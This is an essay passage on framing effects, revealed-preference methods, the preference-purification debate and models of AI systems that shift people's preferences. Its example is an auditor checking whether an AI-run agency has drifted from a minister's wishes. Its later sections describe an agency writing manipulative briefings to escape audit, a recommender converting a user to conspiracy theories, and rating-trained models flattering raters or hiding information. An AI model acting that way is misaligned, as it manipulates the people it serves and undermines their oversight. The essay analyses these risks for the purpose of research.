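Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define a relation between options that they write as P*:

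x P* y if and only if c(M, f) ≠ y for every frame f and every menu M that contains both x and y

A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available. For the auditor, this is a frame-robust preference, one that stays the same under every frame considered.

Suppose the agency could run any of three programmes against the outbreak. A and B are the sure and risky programmes from before, and C is a smaller one that would certainly save 100 people. The scores below come from the value function used earlier for the disease problem, so they are only an illustration.

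| Policy | Forecast | Score under frame 1 ("saved") | Score under frame 2 ("die") |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 of the 600 survive | 105.9 | −438.5 |
| B | One-third chance that all 600 survive, two-thirds chance that nobody does | 92.8 | −417.7 |
| C | 100 of the 600 survive | 57.5 | −533.7 |

The minister's choices rank A over B over C under frame 1, and B over A over C under frame 2. She never picks C when A or B is available, so A P* C and B P* C. If the agency runs C anyway, perhaps because C is the least work, it has drifted whichever briefing she read. P* doesn't rank A against B, because her choice between them depends on the frame.

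This narrows premise 2, because an auditor can test for drift one comparison at a time. The method also takes no side on premise 4. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, not because they reveal some deeper objective, so they don't need to know whether the minister had a ranking before anyone asked her.

### Why the relation never goes in a circle

A baseline that ranked A above B, B above C and C above A would be useless, since the auditor could fault the agency whatever it did. P* cannot contain such a cycle. If it did, a minister offered all three policies under any frame could pick none of them, because the availability of A rules out B, that of B rules out C, and that of C rules out A. This contradicts the framework's assumption that she always picks something. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

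The proof depends on what she would choose from the full menu, so an auditor who only offers her two policies at a time has no such guarantee. Bernheim and Rangel give an example with a single frame, in which a person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. These choices form a cycle. If the person then picks a from {a, b, c}, the cycle breaks, because a has been picked when c was available. P* ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked. So even without framing, P* can leave some options unranked and need not be transitive.

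### What an unranked pair means

A gap is not the same as indifference. If we keep the same value function and vary the number of people the sure programme saves, the minister prefers B under both wordings when that number is below 173, and the sure programme under both when it is above 221. From 173 to 221, her choice depends on the wording. If that meant she was indifferent, she would be indifferent between B and saving 173 people, and between B and saving 221, and therefore between saving 173 people and saving 221, but she clearly prefers saving 221.

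An agency could exploit this. Starting from a programme that saves 221 people, it switches to B, and later from B to a programme that saves 173. Neither switch is worse under every frame, so an auditor who compares each policy only with the last one finds no drift. But 48 more people will die than under the original programme, and the minister would object to that in any wording. The auditor has to compare the current policy with every earlier one that is still available.

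The size of the gap depends on how strongly framing affects her. The example uses an exponent of 0.88, but at 0.95, which is closer to treating every life equally, the unsettled range shrinks to between 189 and 208. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that P* approaches an ordinary preference ranking as a person's choices approach those of someone who consistently maximizes utility.

A gap in P* doesn't show that the minister lacks a preference, either. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who considers only the first few options in a fixed order and picks the best of those. Suppose the agency always lists A before B, and the minister prefers B but reads only the first item on busy days. She orders A when rushed and B when she isn't. P* leaves the pair unranked, although she preferred B all along, because it treats choices caused by her reading order the same as choices that reflect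 her preference.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that no relation can rank a pair that P* leaves unranked without also ranking some option on a menu above one the minister chose from that menu. To rank A above B, the auditor therefore has to disregard the minister's order for B.

### An agency that can write new frames

P* requires agreement under every frame, so adding a frame can break an agreement but can't create one. The agency can therefore add frames to reduce the number of comparisons that count against it. Suppose it writes two more briefings for the minister. Frame 3 is accurate but emphasizes B's two-thirds chance of achieving nothing. Frame 4, also accurate, describes A as letting 400 people die and C as saving 100.

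| Frames considered | Ranking under the latest frame | Settled comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B over C | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| 1 and 2 | B over A over C | A over C, B over C |
| 1, 2 and 3 | A over C over B | A over C |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | C over A over B | None |

A real minister might not fall for frame 4, but if she did even once, the agency could run C and point out that she had never unambiguously rejected it. The worst case is one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a consumer who multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it. Enough advertising can make the consumer choose any product, so someone who sees only which products she has ever chosen learns nothing about what she values.

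The agency discovers that her preference for A over C was never robust to frame 4; it doesn't change how she would have answered that frame. If the auditor counts every possible wording, a sufficiently inventive writer may be able to unsettle almost any preference. The auditor could instead count only a fixed list of wordings, but then somebody has to justify the list. Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, contrast both of these frameworks, which take frames as given from outside, with a model in which frames arise within the decision problem. When an AI-run agency writes its own briefings, the frames don't come from outside.

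Bernheim and Rangel concede that if choices from all conceivable situations count, inconsistency might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide", so they would leave out situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". Applying this remedy to frame 4 requires a test for which frames to leave out.

### Grounds for excluding a frame

Their best reason for discounting a choice is that the person was wrong about what the options were. They imagine someone who picks x after hearing the options described, and y after getting part of the description in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, his choice of x is the better guide. Another example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into the road as a car comes from the right. He didn't know the car was coming, so his choice to step out doesn't show that he wanted to be hit.

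The auditor might only need to ask the minister a simple question. If she reads frame 4 and can't say whether A or C saves more people, the auditor can discard her order for C. The auditor can also discard her order under the "saved" briefing if she took 200 to mean "at least 200". But if she understood both briefings and still switched between A and B, misunderstanding is no reason to discard either choice. An article on the LSE blog argues that inconsistent choices may reflect different but equally permissible ways of trading off what a person cares about, so we need a specific reason, such as a false belief, to treat any of them as a mistake.

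Bernheim and Rangel consider several other grounds, and none of them would settle A against B:

- *Coherence.* An auditor could keep the choices that fit together and ignore isolated anomalies. But any set of choices is coherent if it is small enough, and the minister's ranking is perfectly coherent within each frame.
- *Simplicity.* People may process information better when they choose once between two options. The two briefings are equally simple, though, and relying only on pairs allows circles back in.
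- *Frequency.* The auditor could follow whichever answer she gives under most frames. But frames are easy to multiply, and an agency that favoured A could write 50 variations on "saved". A rare frame may also be the one that helps her decide well.
- *Her own choice of frame.* The minister could say which briefing she would rather decide by. But that is just another choice, which somebody has to put to her in some wording, and asking her to choose that wording only repeats the problem.

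The last objection seems too strong for a principal with authority over her agency. She can order it to use one wording, and it would have to obey. But she can't use that order to establish that her answers in the approved wording were her real wishes and her other answers weren't.

Whoever excludes frames can also determine the result. If the auditor strikes out frame 1 from the original pair, the minister unambiguously prefers B to A, and if he strikes out frame 2, she unambiguously prefers A to B. An agency could abuse even a rule against manipulative briefings. If it wanted B, it could write a blatantly manipulative "saved" briefing and wait for someone to ban the wording. The agency therefore can't be allowed to write the list of admissible frames, and it would be safer to fix the list before anyone knows which programme each wording favours. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring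 welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that theorists have to be explicit about the values behind how they characterize a person's welfare. An auditor who excludes a frame for any reason other than a misunderstanding likewise has to be explicit about the values behind that decision.

### What groups reveal when each person answers once

To apply P*, the auditor has to know what the same person would choose under each frame. Usually he knows only one answer. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what he can still learn about a population that faces two options under two frames. They make four assumptions:

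1. Each person prefers one of the options, and the frame doesn't change which.
2. Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose, as when an experimenter assigns frames at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

The method depends on the fourth assumption, which implies that only people unaffected by the frame ever choose against it. In the original disease problem, the "die" wording pushes people towards the gamble, so the 22% who took the sure programme must be people who would take it under either wording. The "saved" wording pushes people towards the sure programme, so the 28% who gambled must be people who would always gamble. The remaining 50% follow the wording.

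Let p be the share who choose an option when the frame pushes against it, and q the share who choose it when the frame pushes towards it. Among the consistent people, the share who prefer the option is

p / (p + 1 − q)

The share of consistent respondents who prefer the sure programme is 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 44%. A small majority of them therefore seem to prefer the gamble, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The 95% range for the 44% figure runs from about 34% to 54%, using the formula for sampling error in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018).

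The estimate also changes if some people react against the frame. Suppose 10 in every 100 would gamble when they read "saved" and play safe when they read "die". Then only 12 always play safe and 18 always gamble, so 40% of the consistent people prefer the sure programme. In the most extreme case that fits the data, 22 people react against the frame and the only six consistent people all prefer the gamble. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring people who react against the frame always moves the estimate towards 50%, so the true share is still below half, as the 44% estimate implies.

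The first assumption may be the weakest. For respondents who read "200" as "at least 200", the new wording changed the options themselves, not just how they were framed, so their switching does not show inconsistency.

### Enrolling in a pension

Goldin and Reck apply the method to data from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's study of a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the firm's pension plan. After that the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% among the 4,185 employees hired in the year before the change and 85.9% among the 5,702 hired in the year after.

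If the default only ever moved people towards itself, 49.1% of employees would have enrolled under either policy and 14.1% would have stayed out under either. That makes 63.2% consistent, and 77.7% of those prefer to enrol. Enrolment was higher under the automatic policy in every group by pay, age, sex and race, as the fourth assumption predicts, but a few individuals could still have moved against the default.

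For the other 36.8%, whose enrolment depended on the default, the answer changes with what one is willing to assume:

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
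| They followed the default because the decision mattered too little to them to be worth the effort | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The simple extrapolation in the second row is probably wrong, because groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and consistent high earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling than consistent low earners.

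Some evidence suggests that the method measures a real preference. An employee had to stay for two years to keep the firm's contributions, so people who expected to leave early had less reason to join. The groups that Goldin and Reck estimate to be keenest on enrolling were also the most likely to be at the firm two years later, and the relationship was very close. But a bias that operates under both policies could still distort their estimates. Someone who always stays out because he can't resist spending the money now would count as preferring to stay out.

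### From a population to one minister

The auditor can't infer a particular principal's wish from any of this. The 44% figure describes a group of people who would have answered the same way under either wording, and he doesn't know whether the minister is one of them. If she orders the sure programme after reading about lives saved, she may well be someone whose choice depends on the wording.

An order that goes against the wording is much more useful. If she reads about lives saved and still orders the gamble, then on the fourth assumption she would have ordered it after the "die" briefing too, so a single answer gives the auditor a frame-robust preference. But that assumption is riskier to make about one person than about a group. A minister who suspects her agency of pushing the sure programme might order the gamble for that reason, and might not have ordered it after the "die" briefing.

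The auditor might treat the minister's own decisions as the population, assigning the wording at random over a few hundred similar decisions and estimating how often her orders depend on it. He would have to control the assignment himself, because if the agency chose the wording, it would use "saved" in just those cases where it expected the word to work, and the second assumption would fail. Even a well-run trial would give him a proportion across many decisions, not her wish about this outbreak.

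The preferences of people who follow the frame are even harder to recover. Goldin and Reck say the four assumptions place no restrictions on those preferences. In the disease problem, the 50% who follow the frame might all prefer the sure programme, or none might, so its true support in the whole group could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. If some people react against the frame, the range widens to between 0% and 94%. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how being easily swayed relates to what people prefer, and the pension table shows how much the result can depend on that assumption.

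The method also assumes that the people who follow the frame prefer one of the options, so it can't count as evidence against premise 4. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that some researchers doubt this assumption, and suggest that anyone who shares the doubt should stop at the estimate for people who choose consistently.

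## The philosophical dispute over underlying preferences

If Goldin and Reck's assumption is true of the minister, she has a preference that the auditor can't identify but that a better method might one day reveal. If it is false, she has no such preference for any method to reveal. Her conflicting orders would look the same to him either way. Economists and philosophers have argued for the past decade about whether such hidden preferences exist, often using the example of a man called Joe who must choose between cake and fruit.

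### Treating inconsistent choices as mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and use that to measure what is good for her. This approach is called preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) find it in several lines of research.

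Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on nudges concerns ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food the director displays most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein want the director to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues take this standard to be the choices the customers would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

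In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a more exact method for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey, but they are inconsistent. The method fits prospect theory to the answers, treats loss aversion and the distorted weighting of probabilities as biases, removes them, and uses what is left to choose the treatment.

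If purification worked for the minister, premise 4 would be false, because the corrected answer would have a better claim than at least one of her orders. But even without those two biases, her choice could still depend on whether she was counting survivors or deaths, and someone would then have to decide which starting point was the mistake.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They see no psychological evidence for this inner agent. There is no obvious reason to expect even slow, reflective thinking to produce a complete ranking by itself, as the inner agent would. Reflective thinking evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and mostly helps when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

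Their main thought experiment begins with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent, and would pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact. If purification is right, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers. Would that choice still depend on which item was more prominent?

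Infante and colleagues think prominence could affect SuperReasoner's choice. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could rank the two if some formula combined these facts, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. He may therefore be unable to say which is better overall. He shares Joe's feelings, so he still feels inclined to take whichever is more prominent, and doing so would break no principle of sound reasoning.

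Even if a rational person must have a complete ranking, so that SuperReasoner has to fill the gap, arbitrarily if necessary, this wouldn't show that Joe had the same ranking all along. Infante and colleagues interpret Savage's change of mind about Allais's problem in a similar way. To decide which choice to reverse, Savage asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million, and found that he wouldn't. In their view, this was a reasonable way to become consistent, but he had only added another inclination to the conflicting ones and decided to trust it.

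The thought experiment has a weakness. Prominence affects Joe through his attention, and SuperReasoner has unlimited attention, so the position of the cake might no longer influence him. A perfectly attentive minister would likewise consider both survivors and deaths whichever briefing she read, and might not switch. But the objection to purification doesn't require her to switch. If perfect reasoning can fail to produce a ranking, the auditor can't assume that one of her orders was a reasoning error. For choices like this, premise 4 would be true because she has no underlying ranking for either order to match.

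Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever she thinks of them. Many health programmes could be ranked in the same way by expected deaths, but the minister's two programmes have the same number of expected deaths.

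### Joe in front of the mirror

Infante and colleagues had criticized the philosopher Daniel Hausman's earlier defence of purification, and he commented on their paper in the same journal issue. He divided their case into three criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He found the first unconvincing and the other two familiar.

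His counterexample was a Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argued that this Joe really prefers fruit, and that we can know this without supposing that an inner agent has weighed everything up. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, responded to his main points:

- **The inner agent.** They had not meant that anyone literally contains one. They meant an assumed capacity to reach the same judgment in every context, and they think Hausman's account of Joe relies on it.
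- **Lack of evidence.** Their complaint was not that latent preferences are hard to detect. They see no general reason to expect that preferences independent of context exist at all.
- **Unbiased questions.** Hausman had suggested experiments that present the options without bias. But choosing between two bets and pricing each one both seem fair, and they often produce opposite rankings.
- **Regret.** Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been too short of money to buy it, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit.

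Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self would not settle the matter, because his answer could depend on where he was asked.

Given the reply about regret, the auditor should be wary of concluding that the minister really wanted the risky programme just because she ordered the sure one and was distressed when 400 people died. She would presumably have been at least as distressed if she had gambled and lost all 600.

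Satisfaction with a choice is no more reliable. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sugden's example of a patient who agrees to an operation after his doctor draws attention to its benefits. Shortly before surgery, he looks at a website that uses the opposite frame, and now he may wish he had refused. He was satisfied with his decision while he saw it as the doctor did, so his satisfaction can't show that the doctor's framing was right.

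Hausman later changed his position. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he accepts that the critics were right about Thaler and Sunstein, and that hidden preferences of this kind conflict with the evidence that people construct preferences as they choose. He still thinks we can correct for false beliefs. Gertrude in *Hamlet* drinks poisoned wine without knowing about the poison, and we can see that she made a mistake without a theory of her inner self. A borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse knows what she is eating, so it is harder to say that her real preference was to refuse it.

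For such cases, Hausman now relies on rules of thumb about what is generally good for people, such as that fruit is healthier than mousse. If the auditor used such rules in the minister's case, the agency would be judged by the public's welfare instead of the minister's wishes. That would change what drift means in premise 1 but leave premise 4 as it is. The rules would also help little with the outbreak, because there doesn't seem to be an uncontroversial one for comparing 200 certain survivors with a one-third chance of 600.

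### Dispositions and commitments that come before the question

A person could have some likes and dislikes before she chooses without having a complete ranking of her options. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson accepts that wording and context often influence preferences. But he argues that much of the evidence for construction reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. He also thinks people have inherent preferences, meaning dispositions to like or dislike things, including things that don't yet exist. Someone who has never used a firm pillow might already be disposed to hate one. He expects such dispositions to matter more when people experience the thing itself.

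*The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's article, tries to combine his view with the evidence for construction, and records his complaint that researchers had exaggerated the role of construction by using methods likely to produce an effect but unlike ordinary life. Another reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), points out that preferences can be both constructed and stable. Context can also affect how much people enjoy something, so their experience of it need not reveal a preference they already had. The same reply objects that the meaning of "inherent" is unclear.

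That last objection seems right. A disposition to enjoy something isn't yet a preference for it over an alternative. But if the minister's dispositions were strong enough to determine her ranking, premise 4 would fail for that choice. The auditor might then identify the hidden answer by watching how she reacts to the results. This could work for office furniture but is less promising for an outbreak she will face only once.

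Commitments are easier to identify. DesRoches uses them to defend a limited kind of true preference in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Suppose Joe is committed to his health, meaning that he thinks he has good reasons to value it, cares about it emotionally and continues to do so across situations. He adopts a plan for eating healthily and resolves to keep to it when tempted. If he then gives in and eats cake, he has made a mistake by a standard he actually holds, not one a perfect version of him would hold.

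This is a good answer to the complaint that true preferences are imaginary, but DesRoches doesn't claim that it covers every choice. If the minister had committed herself before the outbreak to never gambling with lives she could certainly save, the auditor would have good reason to treat the sure programme as her real wish, and premise 4 would fail for this choice. A commitment to saving as many lives as possible on average would not help him, because both programmes save the same number on average. He would also need to know how she came to make the commitment, because a promise never to accept certain deaths while everyone might still live sounds just as admirable but favours the risky programme.

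### Making conflicting attitudes coherent

Another defence of purification does not rely on any hidden process of reasoning. Beck's 2023 account, cited in Thoma's *The precision fallacy* (2026), is about structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit and knows that the choice is up to him, structural rationality requires him to intend to choose the fruit.

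Joe's purified preferences are then the ones he would have if all his attitudes met such requirements but otherwise changed as little as possible. We need not suppose that a rational agent inside him already holds these preferences. They can still be evidence about what is good for him, just as tidied accounts can be better evidence about a business than the original receipts.

But there may be several equally small ways to make someone coherent. Joe could choose the fruit or give up his intention to stay healthy. Beck suggests breaking such ties with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that health is generally good for people, which would favour the fruit.

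The minister's orders may be tied in the same way, since reversing either one would make her consistent and neither change seems larger. Widely shared beliefs about welfare don't break the tie either. Structural rationality would therefore defeat premise 4 only if her other attitudes, such as a prior commitment, fitted one order better than the other. Otherwise it leaves two coherent versions of her and no basis for choosing between them.

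Thoma thinks that ties like this often reflect a real lack of precision in what people want. She gives an example of someone choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

A person who prefers whichever flat has more advantages will choose D over C, E over D, and C over E. She may know exactly what size, commute and nature she wants but have no definite view about how to trade them off. Standard theory requires her to break the circle, but neither the theory nor her desires need determine which of the three choices she should reverse.

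The fallacy in Thoma's title is to infer, from the fact that people ought to have precise preferences, that we can already measure their welfare precisely. She concludes that purification is futile in principle for a person with imprecise desires, even with perfect data. This is the clearest case of having no underlying preference, rather than having one that nobody can identify.

It also means that whoever supplies the missing precision may be adding their own values. Thoma suggests that economists do this when they assume that shoppers really prefer healthier food, or when they correct people's choices to make them risk-neutral. An AI-run agency could do the same to the minister. If it analysed her past orders and reported that she "really" preferred the risky programme, the auditor would need to know how much of that result came from her orders and how much from the model's assumptions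 about risk.

### Several legitimate answers

Some economists and philosophers allow that true preferences can vary with context. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists can still use such preferences as a standard, but that they must first find out why a person's choice depends on context, because the reason determines whether they may correct the dependence.

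To follow this advice, the auditor could correct a misreading but leave the minister's order alone if it rested on a reasonable priority that the briefing had brought to mind. He might then accept her order as what she truly wanted in the context of the briefing she read. But the agency chose that context, so he would be judging the agency by a preference it had helped to select.

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) explains how both orders could be legitimate. She begins by pointing out that the idea of a latent preference is ambiguous. If a latent preference is an actual mental state, anyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her better judgment, which is implausible for people who make Allais's choices. If it is only what a person would want in ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what she wants now. For example,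 someone who knew everything might have no desire to read, but that doesn't tell us whether an ordinary person wants a book.

Thoma's solution starts with direct desires, which are attitudes towards features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People combine these into a preference when they have to choose. In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2024) likewise argues that the mental states behind a choice are often partial evaluations of particular aspects. Such desires can be real and stable without being precise enough to produce a single ranking.

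The minister might want to be sure of saving some people and also want to give everyone a chance, without a settled view of how much each matters. Both of her orders would then be reasonable ways of acting on these desires. Premise 4 would be true of these two programmes, but it would not follow that she had no wishes before she read the briefing. An agency that let all 600 people die would be acting against both desires.

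### Valuing opportunities instead of satisfied preferences

Sugden draws a more radical conclusion from the attack on purification. As Thoma describes it, his opportunity criterion ranks the sets of options open to a person, not the options themselves. If she can choose from {S, R} and then gains a third programme, C, her new set {S, R, C} is better because it adds an option and removes none. This holds even if she would never choose C or her choices are inconsistent.

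This approach suits a principal in one respect. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public decision-makers as their agents. Citizens who know their choices sometimes depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices. The minister could reasonably want the same from her agency.

An auditor using Sugden's criterion would check whether the agency had kept every feasible programme open to her. This check replaces the measure of drift in premise 1 and makes premise 4 irrelevant, because he doesn't have to know what she really wants. But he couldn't use it to compare {S, R} with {S, C}, since each set contains something the other lacks. More seriously, both of the original briefings offer S and R, so he would find nothing wrong if the agency chose its wording to get the order it wanted.

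Thoma argues that Sugden's criticisms don't justify giving up on ranking options. They succeed against methods that look for a complete hidden ranking, but not against Bernheim and Rangel's method, which leaves a pair of options unranked when the choice between them depends on the frame. If someone consistently chooses one option over another, that is good evidence that it serves her direct desires better. If her choice varies and she has made no identifiable mistake, Thoma thinks we should accept that her desires may not settle which option is better. But varying choices are weaker evidence of unsettled desires, since someone in a hurry can fail to act on a settled preference.

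She also leaves open an objection to correcting mistakes at all. Someone who defers to people's judgments about what to aim for might think we should also defer to their judgments about how to achieve it, even when those judgments are wrong. The agency can avoid much of this problem because, unlike the doctor with the unconscious patient, it can ask. If the minister has misread a briefing, the agency can tell her and let her decide whether to change the order.

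## Models of AI systems that change what people want

Correcting a misreading leaves the minister free to decide for herself. But a principal who reads her agency's briefings for years may gradually come to want different things, even if no one could point out a specific error to her. Most methods of training AI ignore this possibility because they treat a person's preferences as fixed. Some researchers have begun to model preferences that change, partly because of what the AI system does.

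### A preference that the system can move

AI researchers often describe decisions over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the action affects which state comes next. A reward function scores every step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a parameter θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It differs from the standard version in two ways:

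- The system's action a can change the person as well as the world, so the next pair (s′, θ′) depends on s, θ and a.
- The score R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, so the same event can be good by her old preferences and bad by her new ones.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur and has more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him. The best policy by his original preferences is never to show him any. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by all the preferences he could come to have.

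### Two outbreaks and several baselines

The minister's case can be modelled in the same way. Suppose she faces two outbreaks a year apart and starts out cautious. If the agency sends the "saved" briefing, she orders the sure programme and is cautious when the next briefing arrives. If it sends the "die" briefing, she orders the gamble and is bold when the next one arrives. These invented scores show how much she values each programme in each state:

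| Her state | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 1 |
| Bold | 1 | 6 |

The agency sends two "die" briefings, and she orders two gambles. The auditor wants to know whether it should have sent two "saved" briefings and run the sure programme both times. Four of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare give these totals, assuming that she would have stayed cautious without the agency's influence:

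| Preference that does the scoring | Two sure programmes | Two gambles | Has the agency drifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she started with | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| The one she holds as each briefing arrives | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | No |
| The one she ends up with | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | No |
| The one she would have had without the agency's influence | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |

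Sending one briefing of each kind never gives the highest total. Judged by the second and third baselines, the agency would have fallen short if it had left her cautious and followed the orders she then gave.

Current training methods come closest to the two baselines under which the agency's conduct is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time use the preference a person has at each moment. Training a language model on people's ratings is more like using the final preference, since raters judge a response after reading it. This can reward the model for winning raters over by flattering them or hiding information.

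### Unwanted influence or excessive caution

Using the minister's original preference also has problems, though it looks safer. If earlier briefings had already made her bold, the agency would keep her bold, even if she later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving the original preference can also change it. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life.

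Using the preference she would have had without the agency avoids some lock-in, but it rules out improvements that depend on the agency's help. For example, a good briefing might teach her to take school closures seriously. Another objective allows only policies that let her preferences develop as they would have anyway, which could prevent the agency from doing much. The auditor could also declare one preference correct, but then he has to defend his choice.

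Making a system look only one step ahead removes some bad incentives. In the minister's case, the system favours the sure programme, because the first gamble scores only 1. But short-sighted systems can influence people too. Clickbait gets attention now but makes readers trust the site less later, so a system that ignores the future has no reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every preference the person could come to have. It then discards any acceptable policy if another is better by at least one of these preferences and no worse by the others. This permits influence that the person would welcome under any of these preferences.

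In the minister's case, the result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means continuing with "saved" briefings and the sure programme, two gambles are unacceptable, because her cautious self scores them at 2 instead of 6. If inaction means letting all 600 people die in each outbreak, which both selves might score at 0, every plan is acceptable and no plan is better than another under both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

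"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight objectives for AI systems that can change people's preferences. It finds that each one either can reward influence people wouldn't want or can be so cautious that doing nothing is sometimes the only acceptable policy. The paper suggests that there may be no straightforward solution. But it points out that people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and expresses the hope that AI systems can too.

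This result supports premise 4. The analysis assumes that everyone knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change, so poor measurement doesn't explain the disagreement between baselines. Carroll and colleagues also show that retelling Bob's story can make the same influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. Similarly, the "die" briefing might trick the minister or make her notice deaths she had been ignoring, and the scores would be identical in both cases.

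However, these small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The model also gives the minister a definite preference at every moment, so it describes a wish that changes but leaves out the possibility that she has none until she reads the briefing. Some comparisons stay settled, as with frame-robust preferences. If an agency runs a programme that her cautious and bold selves both rank last, it has drifted by any of these baselines.

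### Five limits on how preferences may change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The minister may want to finish reading and go home, aim to end the outbreak, think of herself as someone who keeps her promises, and value fairness.

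Their model comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system that changes over time. At each step, the next state of the world x, her layered preferences θ and her beliefs b depend on their current values and on two other things:

- a, the system's action, such as running a programme
- m, the interaction structure, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for answers

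The model therefore represents wording separately, so an auditor could in principle ask whether the minister changed because of what the agency did or because of how it described it. The model also separates beliefs from preferences, which Carroll and colleagues combine in θ. Kanwal and Tran expect designers and institutions to determine m, but in an AI-run agency the systems that recommend a programme would also write the briefing.

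The system tries to maximize its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five conditions. Each one runs into a difficulty in the minister's case:

| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference stays below a limit | The agency could reduce conflict by weakening one of her values |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she is not too dissatisfied with what happened | An agency that has won her over will pass |
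| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have left them | Nobody can observe the same minister under both policies |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences do not grow | Her forecasts can be equally accurate after either wording |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her future options | An outbreak forces a choice now |

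The condition on factual errors is the easiest to measure. The auditor can compare the minister's written forecasts with the evidence, or score her stated probabilities against what later happens. But this condition might not detect omissions, just as it might not detect a choice between equivalent wordings. If she already assumed that the schools would stay open, a briefing that didn't mention the closures would not increase her error.

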